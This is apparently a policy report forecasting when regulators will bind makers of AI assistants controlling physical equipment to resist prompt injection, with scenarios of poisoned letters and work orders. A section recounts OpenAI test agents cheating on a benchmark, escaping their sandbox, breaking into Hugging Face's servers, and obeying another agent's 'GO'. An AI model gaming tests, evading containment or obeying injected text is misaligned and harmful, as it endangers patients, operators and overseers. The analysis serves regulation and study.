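The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for products covered by other EU laws. The amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

The European Union gave late standards as a main reason for the delay. Without finished standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves what Article 15 requires, and many countries had not yet set up the authorities that would check their compliance. The EU refused a similar request from machine builders, who also lacked a finished standard, but the AI Act needed standards on more subjects, as well as new supervisors. A standard for language attacks is also harder to write than one for machine controls, because the committee can't specify a protection that always works.

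The AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to a system already on the market before their delayed start date only if its design changes significantly after that date. A manufacturer that sells even one unit before then can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

This exemption could discourage security improvements. Suppose a manufacturer wants to replace an assistant's language model with one that resists prompt injection better. If the replacement counts as a significant change, the whole product loses its exemption and needs a new assessment, so the manufacturer might keep the weaker model. The Commission could reduce the problem by explaining that a change made only for security is not normally significant, although a new model can change a product's behaviour in many other ways.

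Two other provisions affect how Article 15 will work:

- **The Cyber Resilience Act.** A high-risk system that meets this law's requirements can also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but only if the manufacturer's declaration covers it. This saves paperwork, but it doesn't answer the question of how much resistance to prompt injection is enough.
- **Overlapping product laws.** By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit the AI Act's requirements because another law already gives equal or better protection. Whether general words about "information security" count as equal protection against language attacks could then become an important question.

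### A ban that deals with jailbreaks

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers tools built for this purpose, as well as general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

Users often get around such safeguards with carefully worded requests. Under the explanatory text of the European Union regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. The text's examples of safeguards include training a model to refuse and filtering its output. When someone reports a successful circumvention, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures.

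The ban therefore shows that legislators can write a binding rule for a weakness that has no complete fix. They asked for current good practice and a repair after each known failure, not perfect resistance. The same approach could work for an assistant that controls equipment, if the rule also limited what the equipment can do. A provider can correct an image generator after the first reports of misuse, although the people in the images have already suffered. Correction afterwards is not enough when the first successful attack on a machine can kill someone.

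### "Everything in place"

Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that a Commission spokesperson said in September 2026 that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The spokesperson was answering a question about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. The claim was general, though the question was not about language attacks.

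The claim that existing rules already cover language attacks is strongest for the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025 they have had to test their models against attack and reduce "systemic risks". The code of practice that many of them signed calls for safeguards that withstand jailbreaking. Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to ask companies to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

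After AI models broke into outside systems during tests, critics disagreed about where the EU's AI Act is weak. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the act, told Soares that the AI Office had the legal powers but needed more money, expertise and political support. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, pointed out that the act is product legislation, so it is unclear how the powers apply to a model that nobody has released. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin argued that a company could simply say it had shut down the offending model and moved to another.

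Gori's objection matters less for language attacks, because the assistants people use are already on the market. An attack that works on one model may also work on its replacement, so Pandit's objection matters more. But the Commission's claim has a more basic problem for physical safety, because Article 15 does not yet apply to any product. Supervision is also divided between the AI Office, which oversees the general-purpose model, and national authorities, which oversee medical devices that contain it. The two will have to share what they learn about a new attack.

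### The advice of nine agencies

The most direct official advice on language models and physical equipment is a December 2025 document that CISA and eight other agencies wrote for companies that run critical infrastructure. The other eight are the FBI, the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

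The agencies list prompt injection in a table of risks, with possible effects including loss of service, safety hazards and intruders spreading through the network. But they don't explain how it works or recommend a defence designed for it. They refer readers to general advice on secure design, integration and testing.

The agencies' warning against letting language models make safety decisions is in the same table, under reliability. Their reason is that these models can invent plausible but false information, and the agencies don't mention attackers there.

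The reason the agencies gave matters because models are becoming more accurate. In a few years, a plant manager could decide that the advice is out of date because a new model makes fewer errors than the staff do. That argument wouldn't hold for prompt injection, since a model that is nearly always right in normal use can still obey a hidden instruction. The recommendation would hold up longer if the agencies had given both reasons.

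The recommendation's scope is also unclear. The agencies define safety as functional safety, so the recommendation is against letting a language model decide whether an emergency valve opens. Choosing an ordinary temperature setting is not obviously a safety decision, although raising it could scald someone in a leisure centre's showers.

Much of the practical advice would help against language attacks even though the agencies gave it for broader reasons:

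- Send data out of the control network to the AI system, and don't give the system a permanent connection back in.
- Limit active control by AI unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.
- Give the AI system its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and ordinary machines.
- Make sure that the process can return to conventional automation or manual control.
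- Require suppliers to explain where they have built AI into a product, and let the operator switch it off.

The first item amounts to the network separation that would have blocked the leisure centre attack. The third would only have helped investigators afterwards, by showing that the assistant had requested the hotter water.

The agencies acknowledge that current international standards for AI were written mostly for office systems. They recommend some general standards from ETSI, a European standards body. These developed from a voluntary British code that mentions indirect prompt injection. A water company that wanted to follow a recognised standard for an AI assistant connected to its pumps would therefore have to adapt one itself.

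### The FDA, NERC and NIST

The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the guidance links AI to several security threats, such as poisoned training data, stolen models and "model evasion". The law firm does not list prompt injection, and the closest threat it lists is evasion, in which someone crafts an input that the model misclassifies. The FDA has also recognised a report by AAMI, a medical technology association, that describes 15 types of threat to devices that use machine learning.

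The lack of a specific term may matter less at the FDA than elsewhere, because its staff can ask about anything relevant. Hogan Lovells reports that the agency is asking dramatically more security questions about AI devices, including some whose only connection is a USB port. A manufacturer that submits a device with a language model should therefore expect questions about hostile text, although it can't be sure what answer will satisfy the reviewer.

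NERC's paper on AI in grid operations is advice that auditors can't enforce. The binding CIP standards apply to an assistant if its loss or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. An assistant that can switch a power line would meet that test, but one that drafts tomorrow's maintenance schedule probably would not, even if a false schedule eventually caused an outage.

Once the rules cover an assistant, the company must control access to it, manage changes to its software and protect it against "malicious code". A hidden instruction in an email is malicious but isn't code in the usual sense, so a company could install an ordinary virus scanner, pass its audit and remain exposed to prompt injection. The difficulty of running important control systems in the cloud may currently protect the grid better than this requirement does, because it keeps many of the largest models out of those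 systems.

NIST has done the most detailed work on the attack itself. In January 2025 its AI safety institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published tests of "agent hijacking". This is its term for indirect prompt injection against AI agents, systems that can take actions by themselves. Against one of Anthropic's models, new attacks succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the best existing attack. Repeating a set of attacks up to 25 times raised their average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attempt had had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, the rate would have reached almost 100 per cent, so some tasks were evidently much harder to attack than others.

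A year later the centre asked the public for information on how to secure agents, including against indirect prompt injection. NIST can't penalise anyone, but regulators often use its work in their rules. TSA, for example, drew on NIST guidelines when it wrote its second pipeline directive. A NIST test for agents could become part of a binding rule in the same way.

### Regulators with general powers

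The FTC, the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a law against "unfair or deceptive" business conduct. The law covers most industries and applies whatever technology a company uses.

At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson rejected the idea that companies could blame their AI agents, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. He compared an agent to a tool, and said that when a tool does what a person tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also opposed new laws for now, and said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concluded that companies would need detailed logs of who authorised a task and what limits applied, but that is the columnist's reading, not an FTC requirement.

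The comparison works well when a company gives its own agent a reckless task. But in an indirect prompt injection, a stranger gives the instruction, and the company may be a victim too. The FTC could still argue that the company failed to take reasonable precautions. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the agency bring such a case against the Wyndham hotel group, whose weak security had allowed criminals to steal customers' data. The agency must show that the harm was substantial, that customers couldn't reasonably avoid it, and that benefits didn't outweigh it. A swimmer's burns would probably meet the first two conditions.

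The FTC would find it harder to bring a case over jailbreaks under Ferguson. In 2024 he objected to an order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews, arguing that a developer shouldn't be liable just because others might misuse a general tool. The FTC cancelled the order in December 2025.

The FTC is unlikely to write more specific rules soon. Its head of consumer protection said in January 2026 that there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in its rulemaking plans (National Law Review, *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation*, 2026). In April, Chair Ferguson told lawmakers that the agency would use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims and AI-assisted fraud (Koenig, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*, 2026). Those powers are weak as a first response to a dangerous product, because the FTC normally acts after a problem appears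 and usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general law.

Four UK regulators issued a joint statement on AI agents on 30 October 2026: the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom, the communications regulator. Together they cover consumer rights, finance, personal data and online services. None approves medical devices or inspects factories and waterworks, so a company that connects an agent to physical equipment has to look to other regulators.

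### A hospital infusion assistant

Suppose a company sells an assistant for infusion pumps. It uses a language model to read a patient's notes, test results and letters from other hospitals, and it can adjust the dose of a painkiller within limits a doctor has set. An attacker adds a sentence to a referral letter, making it look like a specialist's note that the patient needs an unusually high dose. The assistant raises the dose to the top of the permitted range, which is safe for most patients but not for this one.

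In the United States the assistant is a medical device because it controls a pump, and section 524B requires a security plan before the company can sell it. According to Hogan Lovells, the application should include a threat model that considers AI, a report on security risks, and the results of penetration tests and of fuzz tests, which send a product many unexpected inputs. A careful reviewer would ask what happens when a letter contains false instructions.

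The company could avoid much of this by selling a different product. Under a 2016 law, software that only advises health professionals is generally not a medical device if they can check the basis for its advice themselves. A version that recommended a dose and cited the notes behind it might qualify for this exemption, depending on the data it used. If it did, the FDA would not have reviewed the software, and a busy nurse might follow the poisoned recommendation without opening the letter.

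In the EU the assistant falls under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, and a notified body would have to assess it. The regulation requires manufacturers to manage information security according to the state of the art, which should cover the attack, since prompt injection is now well known. It also requires them to set out protections against unauthorised access, but this doesn't help here, because the letter arrived through a channel the other hospital was allowed to use.

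Article 15 will add its more specific duty on 2 August 2028. From the same date, the company and the supplier of its language model must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the company needs to comply. Without them, the company can't easily test the model. The European Union regulation also creates separate competence codes for generative AI and agents, so a notified body that understands pumps won't automatically be qualified to assess this one. However, if the company sells its first unit in March 2028, it can avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties until it changes the design, unless the final deadline for public authorities applies to its customers.

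| Question about the assistant | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Does someone outside the company check it before sale? | Yes, the FDA | Yes, a notified body |
| Must the company consider hostile text? | Probably, as part of its threat model | Probably now; more clearly from August 2028 |
| How often may an attack succeed in tests? | No set limit | No set limit |
| Must a person approve each change of dose? | No general rule | No general rule; the AI Act will require effective human oversight |
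| Can the company update the model quickly? | Yes, if the FDA approved a plan for such changes in advance | Major changes need a new assessment and may end the AI Act exemption |
| Does the Cyber Resilience Act apply? | – | No, it excludes medical devices |

The lack of a limit on successful attacks is the hardest gap to fill. A regulator that set one would also have to specify the test conditions, including how often the company must repeat the test with new attacks. Otherwise two companies could report the same figure for very different levels of protection.

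A rule about the source of the text would be easier to write, but neither system explicitly requires that the assistant be unable to change a dose after it reads text from outside the hospital. An FDA reviewer or a notified body could require this for one product, but another reviewer might accept a warning in the manual.

Both systems also depend on what the manufacturer intends its product to do. A nurse might paste the same letter into an ordinary chatbot and ask what dose to set. The chatbot would not be a medical device, because its developer didn't sell it for that purpose. The hospital could forbid the practice, but neither the FDA nor a notified body would have checked how the chatbot responds to a poisoned letter.

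## How and how fast the rules are likely to change

If regulators respond to language attacks as slowly as they did to earlier kinds of attack, a typical binding rule will take effect in 2037. The median delay in the earlier cases was 15 years, and people first publicly demonstrated prompt injection in September 2022. Some rules will probably come much sooner, because the EU has already set dates for them and several US agencies have the powers they would need.

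A rule counts in this forecast only if it is binding, covers a whole type of product or group of operators, and names language attacks or plainly covers them. The AI Act's phrase about inputs designed to make a model err plainly covers them, but general words such as "vulnerabilities" do not. If such words counted, US medical devices and cars under the UN regulation would already have a rule.

### What the record alone implies

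Language attacks are now 4.2 years past the demonstration, and will be 6.3 years past it at the end of 2028 and 9.3 years past it at the end of 2031. Of the seven older cases behind the median, only the grid had a binding rule within 9.3 years, and it got one within six months. The other six had none by then, but six cases are far too few to conclude that the chance of a rule for language attacks by 2031 is zero.

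A yearly rate gives a more sensible starting point. The seven cases spent about 104 years waiting between them and produced four rules, or 3.8 per cent a year. If r is the yearly chance of a rule and t is the number of years, the chance of getting one in that time is:

1 − (1 − r)ᵗ

For a typical sector, this gives a chance of 8 per cent by the end of 2028 and 18 per cent by the end of 2031. The formula assumes the same chance every year, but three of the four rules came after more than 12 years, so these figures may be a little high for an attack only four years old.

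### Seven adjustments

Language attacks differ from the older attacks in ways that should change the yearly chance. The size of each change below is a judgement, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the multiplication.

| Consideration | Change | Yearly chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Older cases alone | – | 3.8% |
| Security duties already in force | Doubled | 7.7% |
| Fast adoption of AI | Raised by half | 11.5% |
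| Political reaction to the 2026 incidents | Raised by a quarter | 14.4% |
| No complete technical fix | Cut by a fifth | 11.5% |
| Postponed EU dates | Cut by a tenth | 10.4% |
| Cuts at CISA | Cut by a tenth | 9.3% |
| Divided responsibility | Cut by a fifth | 7.5% |

The result is about twice the original rate, which implies a 15 per cent chance of a rule by the end of 2028 and a 33 per cent chance by the end of 2031.

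Existing duties get the largest adjustment because much of the delay in the older cases came before regulators had clear authority over security. The FDA waited 15 years for section 524B, but it can now add requirements without going back to Congress. The adjustment is not larger because general wording in the rules can also delay changes. A regulator that thinks its rules already cover an attack may see no need to name it.

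Adoption brings a problem to regulators sooner because companies keep asking them to approve products that have it. There is some sign of this already. CISA and its partners named prompt injection in their advice on operational technology a little over three years after the demonstration, while the first guidance in the older cases took a median of about five years. But a strict rule becomes more expensive once thousands of companies depend on an assistant, and more of them will oppose it.

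### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how it happened.

The test, called ExploitGym, asks agents to exploit flaws in software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. OpenAI had meant the agents to work without internet access and mostly without contact with one another. But the agents found that they could leave messages in an internal service that supplied software packages, and could make the same service fetch web pages. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face passwords and access keys that users had exposed online. Agents then combined these with previously unknown flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers,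 where they looked for solutions to the tasks.

Many of them already had the hidden answer. They kept going because they had read that the grader also checked how they found it, but OpenAI's version did not.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. During these tests, OpenAI had not been running the monitors it uses to check its models' reasoning. It later concluded that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

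Nobody tricked the agents into doing this, so it was a failure of AI behaviour, not a language attack. In one episode that came close, an agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no permission, until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and carried on. As in an indirect prompt injection, it obeyed text from a source with no authority, but the text came from another misbehaving agent, not an attacker.

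*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists later disclosures that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian portal for Medicare statistics in June, without exposing personal information, and that there was unexpected activity on several US government websites.

### Letters, subpoenas and bills

On 3 August, within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, 15 state attorneys general told the company to keep its records and to stop this kind of test until it could show that the tests were under control. Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), said that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. Laws against hacking don't fit the case well because they generally require someone to have broken in knowingly, as the security expert Marcus Hutchins pointed out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

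Later that month the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena under the state's deceptive trade practices law. California opened its own investigation in September and issued a subpoena on the 30th, according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*.

Members of Congress quickly introduced bills but have not passed any of the main ones. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the Hugging Face breach as a reason for the bill.

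The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on oversight of the most capable models, appeared the same day. Its drafters had begun work before the breach, but after it one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed to add language on containing models during tests, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter in which it and other organisations asked the Senate for mandatory standards and independent audits.

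Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of agreement in Congress partly to President Trump's opposition to regulation.

The proposals have since become stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress in early December: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It is the only one with a Republican backer. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so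 even if Congress passed it in July 2027, they would not apply until January 2029.

### Will regulators keep the two problems apart?

Sector regulators will probably address language attacks. An FDA reviewer who asks what happens when a referral letter contains false instructions is asking about an attacker. Legislators and state attorneys general are less likely to address these attacks, because their recent work starts from cases in which models misbehaved on their own. For example, the subpoena from the Alabama Attorney General (2026) covers events in July in which OpenAI's models gained unauthorised access to a computer or account. An assistant that overheated a shower because of a hidden instruction would not fit that description, since it is allowed to use the controls.

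The original *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) had a similar focus. It defines a "critical safety incident" as tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), loss of control of a model, certain kinds of deception by a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A poisoned work order that scalded six swimmers would fall far below those thresholds.

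Congress can distinguish deliberate attacks from accidents. Another July bill, announced by the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) and three other members, would let AI companies share information about security threats. It mainly targets distillation attacks, in which a rival copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers, so it too would do little to protect a hospital or a waterworks.

The two problems will sometimes look the same at first. If an assistant opens the wrong valve, the operator may not know for days whether the model made a mistake or read a hostile message, so a single reporting duty for both would make sense. Some remedies also overlap. After the breach, OpenAI began training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should also help against prompt injection. But a law that requires better containment during tests would not protect a finished product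 from hostile text, and legislators could pass one believing they had dealt with both problems. For this reason the political reaction raises the yearly chance by only a quarter.

### Reasons for delay

Because language attacks have no complete fix, regulators can't require a simple change and then check that it was made, as they can when a car has an open port. This delays rules but doesn't prevent them, as the EU's ban on certain AI-made intimate images shows.

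EU legislators have postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties once and may do so again, especially as there is still no agreed way to test resistance to language attacks. The adjustment for a possible second delay is small because these dates affect only some of the sectors.

Alger reports in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* that budget cuts have led CISA to roll back services for critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security has also had to propose a new framework for working with infrastructure companies after eliminating the old one in 2025, Geller (2026) reports in *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*. The direct effect on rules is limited because CISA can't bind utilities, but agencies with that power, such as TSA, draw on CISA's work.

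US strategy has also moved from preventing attacks towards recovering from them, as Geller (2026) described in June in *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*. This shift could produce useful rules on manual backup that don't mention language attacks. Such rules would not count in this forecast, though they might protect people better than some rules that would count.

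Responsibility for an assistant is usually split between the company that develops the language model, the one that builds it into a product, and the one that runs the product. Each can blame the others after an attack. The developer didn't choose to connect the model to a pump, the product maker can't retrain the model, and the operator can't inspect it. Regulators are split the same way, since the FDA deals with product makers while TSA and NERC deal with operators. The new federal bills would add a regulator for developers. An early draft left most companies that use AI outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

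New institutions also take time to build. The original FRONTIER Act would have relied on licensed private auditors, and ARI warned that a market for them would take years to set up.

### Forecasts by sector

Regulators differ widely in what they can do, which the general figures don't show. The probabilities below are rounded and average about 14 per cent for 2028 and 33 per cent for 2031, close to the general estimate.

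| Case | Rule in force by end of 2028 | By end of 2031 | Likeliest instrument | Likeliest first enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | 15% | 45% | FDA requirements for a new type of AI device | Refusal of an application, 2028–2030, perhaps unpublished |
| Cars, United States | 2% | 10% | Standard for automated driving, if Congress orders one | Recall under the existing defect power, about 2030 |
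| Cars, UN rules | 15% | 45% | Amendment to Regulation No. 155 | Refusal of type approval, after 2029 |
| North American grid | 2% | 10% | Revised CIP standard | Confidential penalty, after 2032 |
| US pipelines | 10% | 25% | Revised TSA directive | Penalty under a directive, after 2029 |
| US water systems | 2% | 10% | New statute, followed by an EPA rule | Order to a utility, after 2032 |
| EU machinery | 50% | 85% | Commission act adding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation | Withdrawal of a product from sale, 2030 or 2031 |

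**Medical device** rules can change without an act of Congress or a long rulemaking. When the FDA authorises a device unlike any already on sale, it can create a new category with "special controls" that bind every later device in that category. For example, if a company applied to sell the first infusion assistant that reads patients' notes, the FDA could require tests with hostile text, and the company's competitors would then have to meet the same requirement. The FAA's special conditions are similar but apply only to one manufacturer's design.

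The UN car regulation is also fairly easy to amend, and misleading signs or voice commands could naturally be added to its list of threats. But member countries may decide that the regulation's existing duty to consider any relevant risk is enough. In the United States, NHTSA has never written a cybersecurity standard for cars, so a recall is much more likely than a new rule.

For the grid, the main obstacle to changing the rules is the procedure for writing them. Companies had to comply with the supply chain standard 4.2 years after FERC first ordered it. If FERC ordered NERC in June 2027 to write a standard on AI, and the process took as long, companies would have to comply from about August 2031. FERC is not known to have given such an order.

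Pipeline rules could change faster, since TSA has replaced its directives about once a year and could add a sentence on AI to the next edition. The EPA, by contrast, would first need a statute and then time to write the rule.

The EU's figure for machinery is the highest because the Commission has a legal deadline of August 2028 to add the AI Act's technical requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The figure is lower for 2028, at 50 per cent, because the Commission could miss the deadline or give manufacturers extra time. The AI Act's own duties for high-risk systems have about an 80 per cent chance of starting on time in December 2027 for water, gas and electricity supply, and about a 70 per cent chance of starting on time in August 2028 for medical devices. European waterworks may therefore be buying AI systems that must resist hostile inputs several years before American waterworks are.

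Enforcement could come before any of these rules, as it did with the Jeep. There is perhaps a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2031 some regulator in the United States or the EU will have penalised a company, refused an approval or secured a recall because a physical product was too easy to manipulate with language. The regulator would most likely rely on an older, general duty. The current state investigations of OpenAI would not count, even if they ended in penalties, because they concern how its models behaved when no one was attacking them.

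### With and without a disruptive attack

The next table covers two scenarios for each sector, one in which a language attack visibly disrupts a service or hurts someone in that sector by the end of 2030, and one in which none does.

| Case | Chance of such an attack | Rule by end of 2031 if it happens | Rule by end of 2031 if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | 20% | 65% | 40% |
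| Cars, United States | 15% | 35% | 6% |
| Cars, UN rules | 15% | 70% | 40% |
| North American grid | 10% | 35% | 7% |
| US pipelines | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| US water systems | 10% | 30% | 8% |
| EU machinery | 20% | 90% | 85% |

Each sector's forecast is the average of the figures for its two possible futures, weighted by how likely each future is. For pipelines, that is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20, or 26 per cent, rounded to 25 in the earlier table.

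The probabilities of an attack are the least reliable estimates here, because there is no past frequency to base them on. They are low partly because attackers have easier methods. The people who shut down water controllers in 2026 did not need to write a persuasive message, because the controllers were open to the internet.

An attack would make the greatest difference for pipelines. Suppose a false inspection report leads an AI assistant to close valves on a fuel pipeline, and filling stations run short of fuel. Within weeks, TSA could order operators to stop language models from sending commands to their control systems. It would do so without public comment, and might have to rewrite the order later, as it did after the Colonial Pipeline attack. A similar attack on a water system would probably lead to hearings and funding first, since the EPA still couldn't issue such an order to every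 utility.

If no attack happens, the rules will mostly change as EU deadlines arrive and as the FDA reviews applications. This is slower than change after an attack, but it gives engineers time to comment on the details. An attack could also happen without anyone recognising it. If the operator keeps no copy of what the assistant read, investigators may blame a faulty model, and regulators would then respond to the wrong problem.

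### Is AI too different for this record to guide?

On one view, the average delay in the older cases is almost no guide to what will happen with AI. Those cases concern products such as pacemakers, cars and pipelines, which change slowly. AI changes every few months, has the attention of presidents and prime ministers, and could become dangerous enough that governments abandon their usual procedures.

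Some evidence supports the objection. The EU's ban on AI-made intimate images took effect less than five months after the regulation that introduced it. The US government has also improvised. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two of Anthropic's models because of their hacking abilities. Hashim and colleagues say the administration now in effect requires approval before an advanced model is released, and that a White House body has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The older cases gave no reason to expect this from a president who opposed regulation in September.

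But these measures also fit the older pattern, in which governments act quickly when they already have a power that covers the problem. The export law was such a power. The AI Act fits too, because the Commission proposed its security requirements in April 2021, before anyone had named prompt injection, much as the industry had drafted the grid standards before the Aurora video. Where Congress has to create a new power, the response to AI has so far resembled the response to the water attacks, with many bills and no law after more than four months.

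The objection also matters less for some sectors than for others. The forecast for EU machinery depends on a legal deadline and the one for water on the EPA's lack of authority, so neither would change much if the older cases were excluded. The objection affects the forecasts for US medical devices and the UN car rules more, because those regulators already have the power to act and the open question is how soon they will use it. If AI led every regulator to act three times as fast as the adjusted estimate assumes, the general chance of a rule by the end of 2031 would rise from 33 to 73 per cent.

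If the sectors adopt rules independently, the forecast gives about a 4 per cent chance that three or more of the seven sectors will have a rule by the end of 2028. The true chance is somewhat higher, because one shared shock could lead several to adopt rules together. Even so, if three or more do have a rule by then, the older cases were probably a poor guide.
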